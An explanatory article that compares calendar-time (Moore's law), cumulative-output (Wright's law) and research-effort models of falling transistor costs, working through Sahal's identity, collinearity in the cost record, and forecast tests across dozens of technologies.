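# Moore's Law and the models that explain it: does transistor progress follow calendar time, cumulative output or research effort?

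## What Moore's law and Wright's law say

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that the trend has held for more than half a century. Wright's law is an older observation, from aircraft factories, that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

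Moore's law and Wright's law are patterns that people noticed in data and then used for forecasting. Moore's law ties progress to the date, and Wright's law ties it to the total amount produced. Total transistor production rose over time for decades, so the historical record alone is a poor guide to whether time, production or something else, such as research, drove the improvement. A generating model is a rule proposed as the cause of a trend, and the dispute over Moore's law is between generating models.

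### Transistors and chips

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A signal at one terminal controls how well a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, conducts between two other terminals. The first transistor dates from 1947. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors, other components such as resistors, and the wiring between them. Engineers have been developing integrated circuits since 1958, according to *New structure transistors for advanced technology node CMOS ICs*.

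In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares chip-making to printing. Manufacturers project patterns of light onto a thin silicon wafer while gases react with its surface, depositing material in some places and etching it away in others. They print many copies of a circuit on one wafer, then cut it up and package the pieces. Some copies fail because of a small misalignment or an impurity, and the share that works is called the yield. Printing a circuit takes about as long with ten components as with ten thousand, so extra components add almost nothing to the cost as long as the yield doesn't fall.

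Shrinking every length in a component to 71% of its former value (1/√2) halves the component's area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Brooks calculates that 25 such steps shrink lengths about 5,800-fold and increase the number of components about 33.5 million-fold. Smaller transistors also need less electric charge to switch, so they switch faster and give off less heat.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

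Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from cost. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so for simple circuits the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. Past some point the yield drops so far that the cost per component rises again. Moore drew this as a graph. A compact version is that if a processed and packaged piece of silicon costs F, and a fraction y(N) of circuits with N components work, then each working component costs about

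F / (N · y(N)).

In a simplified case where each of a circuit's N components fails independently with a small probability p, the yield is close to e^(−pN) and the cost per component is lowest at N = 1/p. Halving the failure rate then doubles this lowest-cost size and halves the cost per component.

The doubling in Moore's law refers to the number of components per circuit at which each component is cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the manufacturing cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

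The evidence was thin. Brooks counts four real data points on the graph, for circuits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965, plus a single transistor from 1959 treated as a circuit of one component. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives five points, from 1959 to 1964, for the internal Fairchild paper behind the article. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he had not expected much precision. He wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits had a future, when many customers still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits.

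The horizontal axis of that graph shows only calendar time, but Moore's text also refers to output and engineering effort, the rival explanations. Moore made the forecast for 1970 conditional on producing the circuits "in moderate quantities", and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed" to raise yields. Time, output and effort were all increasing, so Moore did not need to choose between them.

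Moore's 1965 forecast was about right. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth since 1959. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had increased component density about 32-fold. Together, these account for a 640-fold increase and leave a factor of about 100. Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had stopped wasting space on the gaps and connections between components.

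Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but he saw little room left for gains from clever design. The most complex chip of 1975 was a charge-coupled memory, whose storage elements sit side by side with no contacts inside the array, and Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from packing, he expected growth in chip complexity to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum gives another reason for the slower rate, that the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories.

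Moore had allowed five years for the slowdown because Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way, but it came at once. Engineers traced random memory errors to alpha particles from the packaging, and charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to them, so the new memories never reached the market. Chip area and line width alone had multiplied the component count by 640 in sixteen years, doubling it about every 21 months. In 1995 Moore found that this rate fitted the next two decades better than a doubling every two years. Splitting the trend into its parts had therefore produced a better forecast, though Moore still plotted each part against calendar time.

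### Four quantities under one name

In 1995 Moore observed that "Moore's Law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on semi-log paper. Four of these quantities matter here, and they can change at different rates.

The original measure is components per chip, although later writers usually count only transistors. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, point out that this measure mixes the shrinking of transistors with the integration of more of them on one chip. Transistors per area isolates the shrinking. By Moore's 1975 figures, components per chip rose 65,000-fold, but components per area rose only about 3,250-fold because the chips had grown.

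Cost per transistor depends on both density and the cost of processing the silicon. Intel's *Press Kit* includes both in its definition of the law, a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", but the minimal rise in cost is a separate empirical claim. By 1995 Moore was worried about rising costs, because a piece of production equipment that had cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million. Until then the gains had far outweighed such increases, and Moore estimated that a transistor had become on the order of ten million times cheaper since 1960.

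Computing per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. It also depends on how fast the transistors switch and how well designers use them. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months refers to computing speed, not the number of components.

| Quantity | Evidence that uses it |
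|---|---|
| Components per chip | Comparisons of chip progress with the number of researchers |
| Transistors per area | The slowdown in scaling since the mid-2000s |
| Cost per transistor | The long transistor cost record; the slowdown since the mid-2000s |
| Computing per dollar | AI chips and compute forecasts |

The remaining evidence concerns the cost of whole products. Studies of memory chips track the price of each generation, and studies of wartime production track the cost or labour hours of aircraft and other military goods. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports the broadest forecast test, which uses the costs of 62 technologies, most of them unrelated to computing.

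### Wright's aircraft

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922 and published the results in 1936 in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost, or a part of it such as labour, against an aircraft's place in the production sequence. The curve fell steeply and then flattened, and on logarithmic scales it looked like a straight line. The samples were small, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

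Labour costs fell most as quantity rose. Materials and overheads also became cheaper, but *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that Wright found material costs fell much less. Across aircraft assembly in general, the time per aircraft typically fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, according to *Learning and Experience Curves*, a review of this literature.

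Wright's original formula gave the average cost of all aircraft built so far, as Colasuonno (1967) explains in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. It assumed no major design changes during production. Later users mostly apply the same formula to the cost of the latest unit, which changes the height of the curve but hardly changes its slope once production is well under way.

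Wright attributed the fall in costs to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes to disrupt them, the spreading of set-up time over more aircraft, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, judges that only one of these explanations unambiguously describes an organisation learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale equally well. Mishina goes further and suggests that Wright quite possibly had no preference between cumulative output and the rate of output. Aircraft came out so slowly and in such small numbers that the sequence number was the practical measure to plot. Later researchers also tried elapsed time as the measure of experience, on the theory that people improve a process by thinking about it as well as by repeating it.

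Wright's successors did much to develop the idea that cumulative output itself lowers costs. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group extended it from labour on one product to all costs, and asserted that these fall 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. This broader version is usually called the experience curve.

### The two laws as formulas

Let C be the cost of one unit and t the time in years. The generalised form of Moore's law, here the calendar-time model, is

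C = C₀ · e^(−m·t),

where C₀ is the cost at the start and m is the yearly logarithmic rate of decline. Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln C₀ − m·t. On a log-linear plot, with cost on a logarithmic axis and years on an ordinary one, this is a straight line that falls by m each year.

Now let Z be cumulative output, the number of units ever made. Wright's law, here the cumulative-output model, is

C = A · Z^(−b),

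where A is the cost of the first unit and b is the learning exponent, which measures how strongly cost responds to output. Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln A − b · ln Z. This is a straight line only on a log-log plot, with both cost and cumulative output on logarithmic axes, and its slope is −b.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(1/2) each year, or about 41%. If cost per transistor halves every two years, it falls by 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29%, each year, and m is 0.35. The two rates are equivalent, because a 29% fall in cost per transistor lets a dollar buy about 41% more transistors.

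Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), where b is the learning exponent. The learning rate, the share by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets out. An exponent of one third gives a learning rate of about 21%. This is the aircraft industry's old rule of thumb, which RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls both the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The second name refers to the roughly 80% of the cost that remains after each doubling.

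The two models' predictions can differ because cumulative output may take a month or a decade to double. Suppose a factory with a Wright's law exponent of one third builds one aircraft a month. The eighth aircraft costs half as much as the first. Cost halves again by the 64th, more than five years in, and again by the 512th, after almost 43 years. If cost halved every two years instead, it would have halved 21 times by then. But if cumulative output doubled every eight months, it would double three times in two years, so cost would halve every two years and the models would agree exactly. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can hold at once when cumulative output grows exponentially, a condition that later writers call Sahal's identity.

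In a research-effort model, progress depends on how much research people do, usually with diminishing returns. Output could still predict cost under such a model, because firms that expect to produce more have more reason to invest in research.

If the calendar-time model is right, a forecaster needs to know only the date. Otherwise the forecaster must first predict production or research effort, and any error carries over into the cost forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, find that forecasting from calendar time is more convenient and just as accurate when business continues as usual. They consider cumulative output useful when a government wants to know what it would gain by raising production, provided that production causes costs to fall.

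## The transistor cost record: one curve, two explanations

The usual record of transistor costs tracks average prices. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) divided the chip industry's revenue by the number of transistors it shipped for each year from 1968 to 2004. By 2004, the average transistor sold for about a ten-millionth of a dollar, and the industry was shipping more than a billion billion a year. Revenue rose and fell with the business cycle, but Moore saw "no bumps and wiggles" in the curve for transistor output.

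Transistor costs fairly closely follow both Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output. When output grows exponentially, either law follows from the other. Transistor output has grown so smoothly that its effect on cost is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

### Sahal's identity

Devendra Sahal worked this out in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979). Suppose cumulative output Z grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, from a starting value Z₀:

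Z = Z₀ · e^(r·t).

Put this into the cumulative-output model, C = A · Z^(−b):

C = A · (Z₀ · e^(r·t))^(−b) = A · Z₀^(−b) · e^(−b·r·t).

The term A · Z₀^(−b) doesn't change with time. It is the cost at the start, C₀. So

C = C₀ · e^(−b·r·t),

which is the calendar-time model with a yearly rate of decline of

m = b·r.

This last equation is Sahal's identity. Wright's law and Moore's law give the same cost curve as long as r stays constant.

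The algebra also runs backwards, as Nagy and colleagues show. Start with cost falling at rate m and output growing at rate r, and assume no connection between them. Solving the output equation for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/r. Substituting this into the cost equation gives

C = C₀ · (Z/Z₀)^(−m/r).

That is Wright's law with a learning exponent of m/r, even though output does not affect cost in this setup. Any other total that grew exponentially over the same years would predict cost just as well as output does.

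Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* calls Moore's law "a special case of the learning curve". But when output grows exponentially, each law can be derived from the other, so their equivalence can't settle which one explains the fall in cost.

The identity requires cumulative output, Z, to grow exponentially, which it does if yearly output has grown exponentially for long enough. Yearly output is then r·Z, a fixed fraction of cumulative output, so both grow at the same rate. Cumulative output grows more smoothly, because a bad year for sales cuts that year's output sharply while the total still rises. Lafond and colleagues derive that if yearly output follows a random walk with average growth g, the variance of growth in cumulative output is approximately the variance of growth in yearly output times tanh(g/2), which is always below one.

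At the growth rate of transistor output, this factor is about 0.28, so the swings should shrink by nearly half. In the data they shrank less, from a standard deviation of 0.157 to 0.122. Products whose output grows more slowly lose almost all their swings. For milk, cumulative output grew so evenly that the standard deviation of its growth rounds to zero, so no regression on milk could separate the effect of output from that of time.

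### Estimates for transistors and memory chips

Lafond and colleagues estimated m, r and b for 51 products, including transistors and DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. They list Moore's 2006 chapter among their sources. The halving times and learning rates below follow from their estimates.

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 38 | 37 |
| Rate of cost decline, m | 0.498 | 0.446 |
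| Fall in cost per year | 39% | 36% |
| Time for cost to halve | 17 months | 19 months |
| Growth of cumulative output, r | 0.582 | 0.634 |
| Time for cumulative output to double | 14 months | 13 months |
| Fitted learning exponent, b | 0.849 | 0.680 |
| Exponent from Sahal's identity, m/r | 0.856 | 0.703 |
| Learning rate from fitted b | 44% | 38% |

The two descriptions give the same result in the transistor column. Cost halves every 17 months, and in that time cumulative output doubles about 1.17 times. Each doubling reduces cost to 55.5% of its previous level, so 1.17 doublings reduce it to 0.555^1.17 = 0.50, or half. Both learning rates are roughly twice the 20% of the old aircraft rule, in large part because of how the industry counts output.

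Nobody has a full count of the units made since a product's first day, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the output before records began. They assumed that it had grown at the same average rate as afterwards, which makes the starting total equal to the first year's output divided by the yearly growth rate. This comes to more than a century's worth of production for milk but only about 1.3 years' worth for transistors, which later output soon far exceeds.

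The identity holds to within 1% for transistors and a little over 3% for DRAM. The small gaps come from the way Lafond and colleagues fitted b. Let X be the change in ln Z from one year to the next, and Y the change in ln C. Their estimate is

b = −Σ(X·Y) / Σ(X²),

with the sums taken over all years. If X had been exactly r every year, this would reduce to m/r. Growth did vary a little, so the two numbers differ a little.

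More importantly, this formula fits a line through the origin, which assumes that cost doesn't change in any year when cumulative output doesn't grow. If transistors had been getting cheaper at a steady rate for a reason unrelated to output, the whole decline would still have appeared in the regression as an effect of output. A good match between b and m/r is therefore no evidence that output lowers cost.

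A better test would add a constant to the regression to represent any steady decline in cost that doesn't depend on output. Lafond and colleagues left it out, but its effect for transistors can be roughly estimated from the averages and standard deviations in their table. The learning exponent drops to about 0.7, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 1.3, and the steady decline is about 0.1 a year. At the low end of that range, time accounts for nearly all of the fall in cost, while at the high end output accounts for more than all of it and time alone would raise costs.

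The range is this wide because of collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables move so closely together that a regression cannot separate their effects. Cumulative transistor output grew by 0.58 a year, give or take 0.12. That growth is nearly constant, and this regression also represents time with a constant.

The range only just excludes zero, so the yearly transistor data slightly favour output. The cumulative-output model also leaves less scatter unexplained, with a standard deviation of yearly cost changes of 0.226, compared with 0.240 for the calendar-time model. For DRAM the two figures are almost the same, at 0.380 and 0.383. Even for transistors, this is weak evidence about causes, because cheaper transistors also sell in larger numbers, and finer manufacturing both lowers the cost of transistors and raises the number made.

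### Ten years ahead

The two models give different forecasts once r changes. With the transistor estimates, the calendar-time model needs only m to project cost ten years forward from any starting date. Cost falls about 145-fold, since e^(0.498 × 10) ≈ 145, whatever the industry produces. In the cumulative-output model, the fall equals the factor by which Z grows over the ten years, raised to the power 0.849.

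| Output over the ten years | Growth of cumulative output | Cost fall, calendar-time model | Cost fall, cumulative-output model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r stays at 0.582 | 337-fold | 145-fold | 140-fold |
| r halves to 0.291 | 18-fold | 145-fold | 12-fold |
| Yearly output stays frozen | 6.8-fold | 145-fold | 5-fold |
| r rises to 0.8 | 2,980-fold | 145-fold | 890-fold |

The two numbers in the first row would be equal if Sahal's identity held exactly. In the other rows, the two models differ by a factor of up to nearly 30, although both are based on the same historical record.

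The frozen-output case needs one extra step. At the starting date the industry is adding to its total at a rate of r·Z₀ a year. If it holds that rate for ten years, it adds 10·r·Z₀, and

Z = Z₀ + 10·r·Z₀ = Z₀ · (1 + 10r) = 6.82 · Z₀.

Raising 6.82 to the power 0.849 gives a cost fall of about 5-fold. The industry still makes nearly six times as many transistors in ten years as in its whole previous history, but its cumulative output doubles fewer than three times, against more than eight if the old growth had continued. Under Wright's law, the fall in cost depends only on the number of doublings.

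Even when annual output is frozen, the forecasts stay close at first. After one year, the cumulative-output model predicts a 32% fall in cost, compared with 39% for the calendar-time model. After two years, the predicted falls are 48% and 63%. By the tenth year, cumulative output is growing by less than 9% a year, so the cumulative-output model predicts that cost will fall by only about 7% a year.

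An observer would need about four years to tell the models apart if r halved, and about the same if output froze. Yearly changes in transistor cost have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. If the yearly shocks are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.24·√n after n years. With r halved, the two forecasts diverge by about 0.25 a year, so the gap reaches two standard deviations after about four years.

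A smaller change in growth can go undetected for decades. Moore recalls a period in the 1970s when the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year, which means that r was above 0.69. With r at 0.69 instead of the average 0.58, cost falls only about 0.09 a year faster under the cumulative-output model. Growth would have to stay at that rate for more than 25 years before the difference exceeded the noise by two standard deviations. This rough calculation ignores the uncertainty in b and m, which would make the required period longer. It explains how an industry can have fast and slow years without revealing which model is right. Nagy and colleagues studied far more products and still had too few examples of uneven output growth to distinguish the two laws.

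Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, had the same difficulty with spacecraft. They fitted both laws to the working lives of craft sent to explore other bodies in the solar system, and the typical errors were almost equal, at 2.485 for Moore's law and 2.459 for Wright's. They also looked at satellites, measuring output by the number that ended their lives each year, which rose quickly and then levelled off. Both fitted curves suggest that satellites will last longer in future, but by noticeably different amounts.

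The cumulative-output model needs a forecast of output, which can be badly wrong. Moore describes a 1964 conference panel where three executives made predictions about the chip industry. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that perform one logical step) a year within about ten years. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on one wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10.

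Together, these predictions implied that the world's yearly output would fit on 3,000 wafers costing $30,000 in total to make. The industry did reach Knowles's figure, which Moore had thought ridiculous at the time, and Hogan's was close after allowing for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty, whom Moore had considered the perceptive one, forecast far too little output. This is only one panel, but its forecasts of density and wafer cost were much more accurate than its forecast of demand.

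More recent output forecasts have the same problem. New Electronics' *The cumulative number of transistors produced is set to boom* describes how Wally Rhines, a veteran chip-industry executive, fitted a Gompertz curve to cumulative transistor output. This is an S-shaped curve on which growth is slowest at the start and the end, and Rhines placed the industry's whole history so far near the bottom. If he is right, output will still rise enormously, but the height of an S-curve is hard to judge from its lower end.

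Rhines also expects the price of transistors to fall more slowly in the long run, because a larger cumulative total takes longer to double. His chapter on learning curves, published by SemiWiki, puts the fall in revenue per transistor at about 32% a year in 2019, compared with 39% in the data of Lafond and colleagues. With the exponent fixed at 0.849, the cumulative-output model would produce a 32% fall if cumulative output were doubling every 18 months instead of every 14. The calendar-time model could fit the slower fall only if m had changed. The cumulative-output model can therefore explain the slower fall without changing its exponent, but production figures would have to show that doubling had slowed.

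Revenue per transistor depends on the state of the market as well as the cost of manufacturing, so part of the yearly scatter of 0.24 has nothing to do with technology. During the memory shortage of 2016 to 2018, for example, the price per transistor rose while cumulative output kept growing. Rhines regards this as a temporary departure that a later dip below the trend will offset, and that may be right.

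### Density on both axes

So far output has meant the number of transistors made. This is a natural unit for a study of transistor costs, but the count goes up whenever engineers make transistors smaller, even if the factories process no more silicon than before:

transistors made = silicon area × density.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks down cost in a similar way, multiplying the cost of processing a unit of working silicon by the area each transistor takes up. Since that area is one divided by the density,

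cost per transistor = cost per unit of area ÷ density.

Density appears in both equations. If it doubles, the same wafers carry twice as many transistors, and each transistor costs half as much. On a plot of cost against output, the point moves right and down, as Wright's law predicts, whether or not anyone learned from making earlier transistors.

This matters a great deal for chips because the cost of silicon area hardly changed. Moore said that finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre, or around $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. Microprocessors sold for about twice that and memory for somewhat less. *Constants of the Semiconductor Industry* (Rhines, 2019) traces the observation to a Motorola executive in the mid-1980s and finds that revenue per unit of area was still about the same decades later.

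Processing got more expensive with each new generation of equipment, but manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers. In *Long-Term Productivity Mechanisms of the Semiconductor Industry*, Goodall, Fandel and Huff report that doubling wafer area raised the cost of a new set of tools by only 30–40%. They identify rising density as the main cause of the fall in cost per transistor and the stable cost per unit area as a secondary one.

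This example shows how much of a learning curve could come from density alone. Suppose density doubles every two years, a logarithmic rate of 0.347 a year, on a fixed timetable regardless of output. Suppose also that the cost per unit of silicon area stays constant, so cost per transistor falls at the same rate. Cumulative transistor output grows at its historical logarithmic rate of 0.582 a year.

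A plot of cost against cumulative transistors will then show Wright's law, with a learning exponent of 0.347/0.582, or about 0.60. Cost falls by 34% with every doubling of cumulative output, even though output doesn't cause the fall in this case.

The learning rate rises to 64% if output is measured in silicon area instead. Transistor output grows at 0.582, and density accounts for 0.347 of this, which leaves 0.235 for area. The exponent becomes 0.347/0.235, or about 1.48. Learning per doubling now appears almost twice as fast, even though the factories and their costs are the same, because area takes about three years to double, compared with 14 months for transistors.

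In general, if density grows at rate d and silicon area at rate s, the exponent is d/(d + s) against transistors and d/s against area. The transistor exponent lies between 0 and 1 as long as density and area are both growing. If the industry processed the same area every year indefinitely, this exponent would approach 1, and every doubling of output would seem to halve the cost.

The two-year doubling is a simplification. Flamm finds that new manufacturing generations, each roughly doubling density, arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. If the cost per unit area stays constant, cost per transistor falls by 21% a year at the slower pace and by almost 30% at the faster one. A three-year doubling would lower the two exponents in the illustration to about 0.40 and 0.66.

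The transistor record has an exponent of 0.849, well above the 0.60 of the illustration. Part of the difference comes from inflation, since a constant price per acre in ordinary dollars is a falling price in real terms. Another part probably comes from a shift toward memory chips. Rhines points out that they account for a growing majority of all transistors, and a memory transistor is much cheaper than one in a microprocessor. The average price therefore falls as memory's share grows, even if no single product gets cheaper.

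There is also a more direct way to arrive at 0.849. Moore's average price is revenue divided by transistors shipped, so transistor output helps to determine the price as well as the cumulative total on the other axis. If revenue grows at rate v and transistor output at rate r, the average price has to fall at r − v, and Sahal's identity gives

b = (r − v)/r = 1 − v/r.

Moore reports that industry revenue grew a hundredfold from Intel's founding in 1968 to 2004, a growth rate of about 0.13 a year. Subtracting roughly 0.04 for inflation leaves 0.09. With r at 0.582, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.85.

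So the learning exponent can be calculated from the industry's revenue and shipments, without any data on manufacturing costs. The exponent was high because customers bought vastly more transistors while spending only moderately more. Learning from production may well be one reason they could do this, but the size of the exponent doesn't measure how much the industry learned.

This weakens the best-known industry argument for the cumulative-output model. Rhines (2019), in *Moore's Law is Unconstitutional!*, treats the learning curve as the real law and Moore's law as a by-product. On his account, Moore's law holds only if shrinking features and larger wafers provide most of the savings and cumulative transistor output grows exponentially. His evidence is that Moore's doubling time went from one year to two and then to 18 months. He attributes these changes to growth in transistor shipments,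 which slowed for a time and then recovered. If he is right, the episode could separate the two models, because progress changed pace when output did.

Transistor shipments are the number of chips sold multiplied by the average number of transistors on each. Suppose chip sales grow at a steady rate while the number of transistors per chip goes from doubling every year to doubling every two years. The annual log growth rate of shipments then falls by 0.35. In this example the slowdown in Moore's law caused the slowdown in shipments, but a chart of the two would look the same if shipments had been the cause.

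The timing is also a problem for Rhines's explanation. Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years in 1975 because designers were running out of wasted space to remove, yet he recalls cumulative output more than doubling every year in the 1970s. Rhines would need to show that a measure of output that excludes density, such as wafers processed or silicon area, slowed before progress did.

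Silicon area seems a better unit than transistor count for a theory of learning by doing. Workers and machines get their practice by processing wafers, and they don't get a thousand times more of it when a finer pattern fits a thousand times more transistors on each wafer. But area doesn't account for difficulty, and engineers may learn more from a wafer at the edge of what is possible than from one made with a familiar process. Transistor count has the further problem that a transistor is not a constant product. Nagy and colleagues note that one on a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early, separately packaged one.

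The choice of unit also changes what it means to freeze output. In the illustration, density doubles every two years regardless. If the industry processes the same area of silicon every year for ten years, cumulative area grows by a factor of 1 + 10 × 0.235, or 3.35. With the fitted exponent of 1.48, the forecast is that cost will fall about 6-fold. But yearly output counted in transistors rises 32-fold over the decade, because density doubles five times. With the cost of area unchanged, the cost per transistor also falls 32-fold.

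## Forecast tests on dozens of technologies

A single product whose output grew smoothly can't distinguish between the two laws, but a large enough collection should include some products whose output grew unevenly. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues assembled the largest such collection, covering 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, beer, aluminium, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each one they had annual production figures and inflation-adjusted costs or prices spanning 10 to 39 years. They then tested how well each law would have forecast costs at the time.

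### Six formulas

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. In these, q is the current year's output, Z − q is all output before that year, and a, b, m and s are constants fitted to each technology.

| Formula | Logarithm of unit cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | a − m·t |
| Wright | a − b·ln Z |
| Wright, lagged one year | a − b·ln(Z − q) |
| Goddard | a − s·ln q |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | a − s·ln q − b·ln(Z − q) |
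| Nordhaus | a − m·t − b·ln Z |

In Goddard's formula, costs fall through economies of scale, so a larger plant makes each unit more cheaply regardless of past output. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula combines scale with past experience. Nordhaus's formula is the most relevant to the dispute over Moore's law because it includes both time and cumulative output and could in principle show how much each contributes.

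Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They chose a past year, fitted each formula by ordinary least squares to the data before that year, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. For formulas that depend on output, they used the actual output in those later years. They then repeated the test with other starting years.

They soon had to drop Nordhaus's formula, the only one that could have separated the effects of time and output. It fitted past data well but produced large, erratic forecast errors, the usual sign of overfitting. Collinearity can cause this. Suppose cost falls at 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale while cumulative output grows at 0.58. A learning exponent of 0.86 with no time trend fits this record. So does an exponent of 2 with a time trend that raises cost by 0.66 a year, since 2 × 0.58 − 0.66 = 0.50. A little noise can determine which combination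 the regression produces. If output growth then slips to 0.48, the first combination implies a decline of 0.41 a year and the second a decline of 0.30, and after ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about three.

### How large the errors were

The other five formulas produced 37,745 errors, each the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast cost. Errors grow with the forecasting horizon, and forecasts made in neighbouring years tend to share the same mistakes, so a plain average would mislead. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a model in which the square root of the absolute error grows along a straight line:

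√|error| = α + β · (years ahead).

Each formula has its own α and β, and each technology shifts both by a random amount. The model also allows neighbouring errors to be correlated.

Across the five formulas, α fell between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's headline figure, error growth of about 2.5% a year, is the slope β. It is the yearly increase in the square root of a logarithmic error, so the error in cost doesn't grow by 2.5 percentage points a year. With α at 0.175 and β at 0.025, a typical forecast misses by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

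Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The error of Moore's law grew slightly faster with the forecast horizon than that of Wright's law, a difference that was borderline significant at the 5% level. Goddard's formula did significantly worse than the rest at short horizons. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula grew fastest, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to overfitting from its extra parameter.

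The gaps between formulas are small. A formula with the lowest α and β in the range would typically miss by a factor of 1.45 after ten years, and one with the highest values by a factor of 1.66. No formula was that bad, because none had both of the highest values. Goddard's had the highest α, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula had the highest β. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so the choice of product matters far more to a forecaster than the choice between the two laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

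Nagy and colleagues read Goddard's poor short-term results as a sign that cumulative output carries information that yearly output lacks, and hence that learning matters in addition to scale. This seems to overstate the evidence for learning, because Moore's law also beat Goddard's formula at short horizons and uses no output data. Yearly output fluctuates with the business cycle while costs mostly don't, so any smooth predictor, including cumulative output or calendar time, should do better over a year or two.

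### Moore's law as a random walk

A regression line runs through the middle of the past data, so a forecast made with it starts from the line even when today's cost is above or below it. When Nagy and colleagues projected the price of solar electricity from 2009, just after a few years of rising prices, their forecast dropped sharply in the first year for this reason alone.

Farmer and Lafond replaced the regression line with another calendar-time model, a random walk with drift. The logarithm of each year's cost equals the previous year's, minus a constant, plus a random shock. Each shock changes the cost permanently, whereas a shock to the regression line lasts only one year. Forecasts therefore start from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found these forecasts more accurate on average than the line's, especially at short horizons.

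The random walk also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast should be. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost and τ the number of years ahead. In this formula m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, not the rate of cost decline as elsewhere. The variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future yearly shocks. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ years add K²·τ. The second comes from estimating the trend as an average of m yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m. Projecting that estimate τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². At long horizons the second term is larger.

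For transistors K is 0.240, so K² is 0.0576. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, the variance is 1.73 and the standard deviation is 1.31, or a factor of 3.7 in cost. If the estimated trend equalled the long-run average, the central forecast would be a 145-fold fall in cost, with a range of 39-fold to 540-fold at one standard deviation either way. Using all 37 yearly changes in the transistor record reduces the bracket to 12.7 and the factor to about 2.4, which narrows the range to roughly 60-fold to 340-fold.

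Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They then let shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. The model matched the observed errors when 0.63 of each shock carried over into the next year. For the ten-year transistor forecast based on the full record, this widens the range to between 46-fold and 460-fold.

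Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 to match the errors, but their estimates from the cost records averaged only about 0.25. The larger value may also reflect things the model leaves out, such as trends that shift over time. Still, forecasts improved as they lengthened the estimation window from 4 yearly changes to 16, which suggests that most trends were fairly stable.

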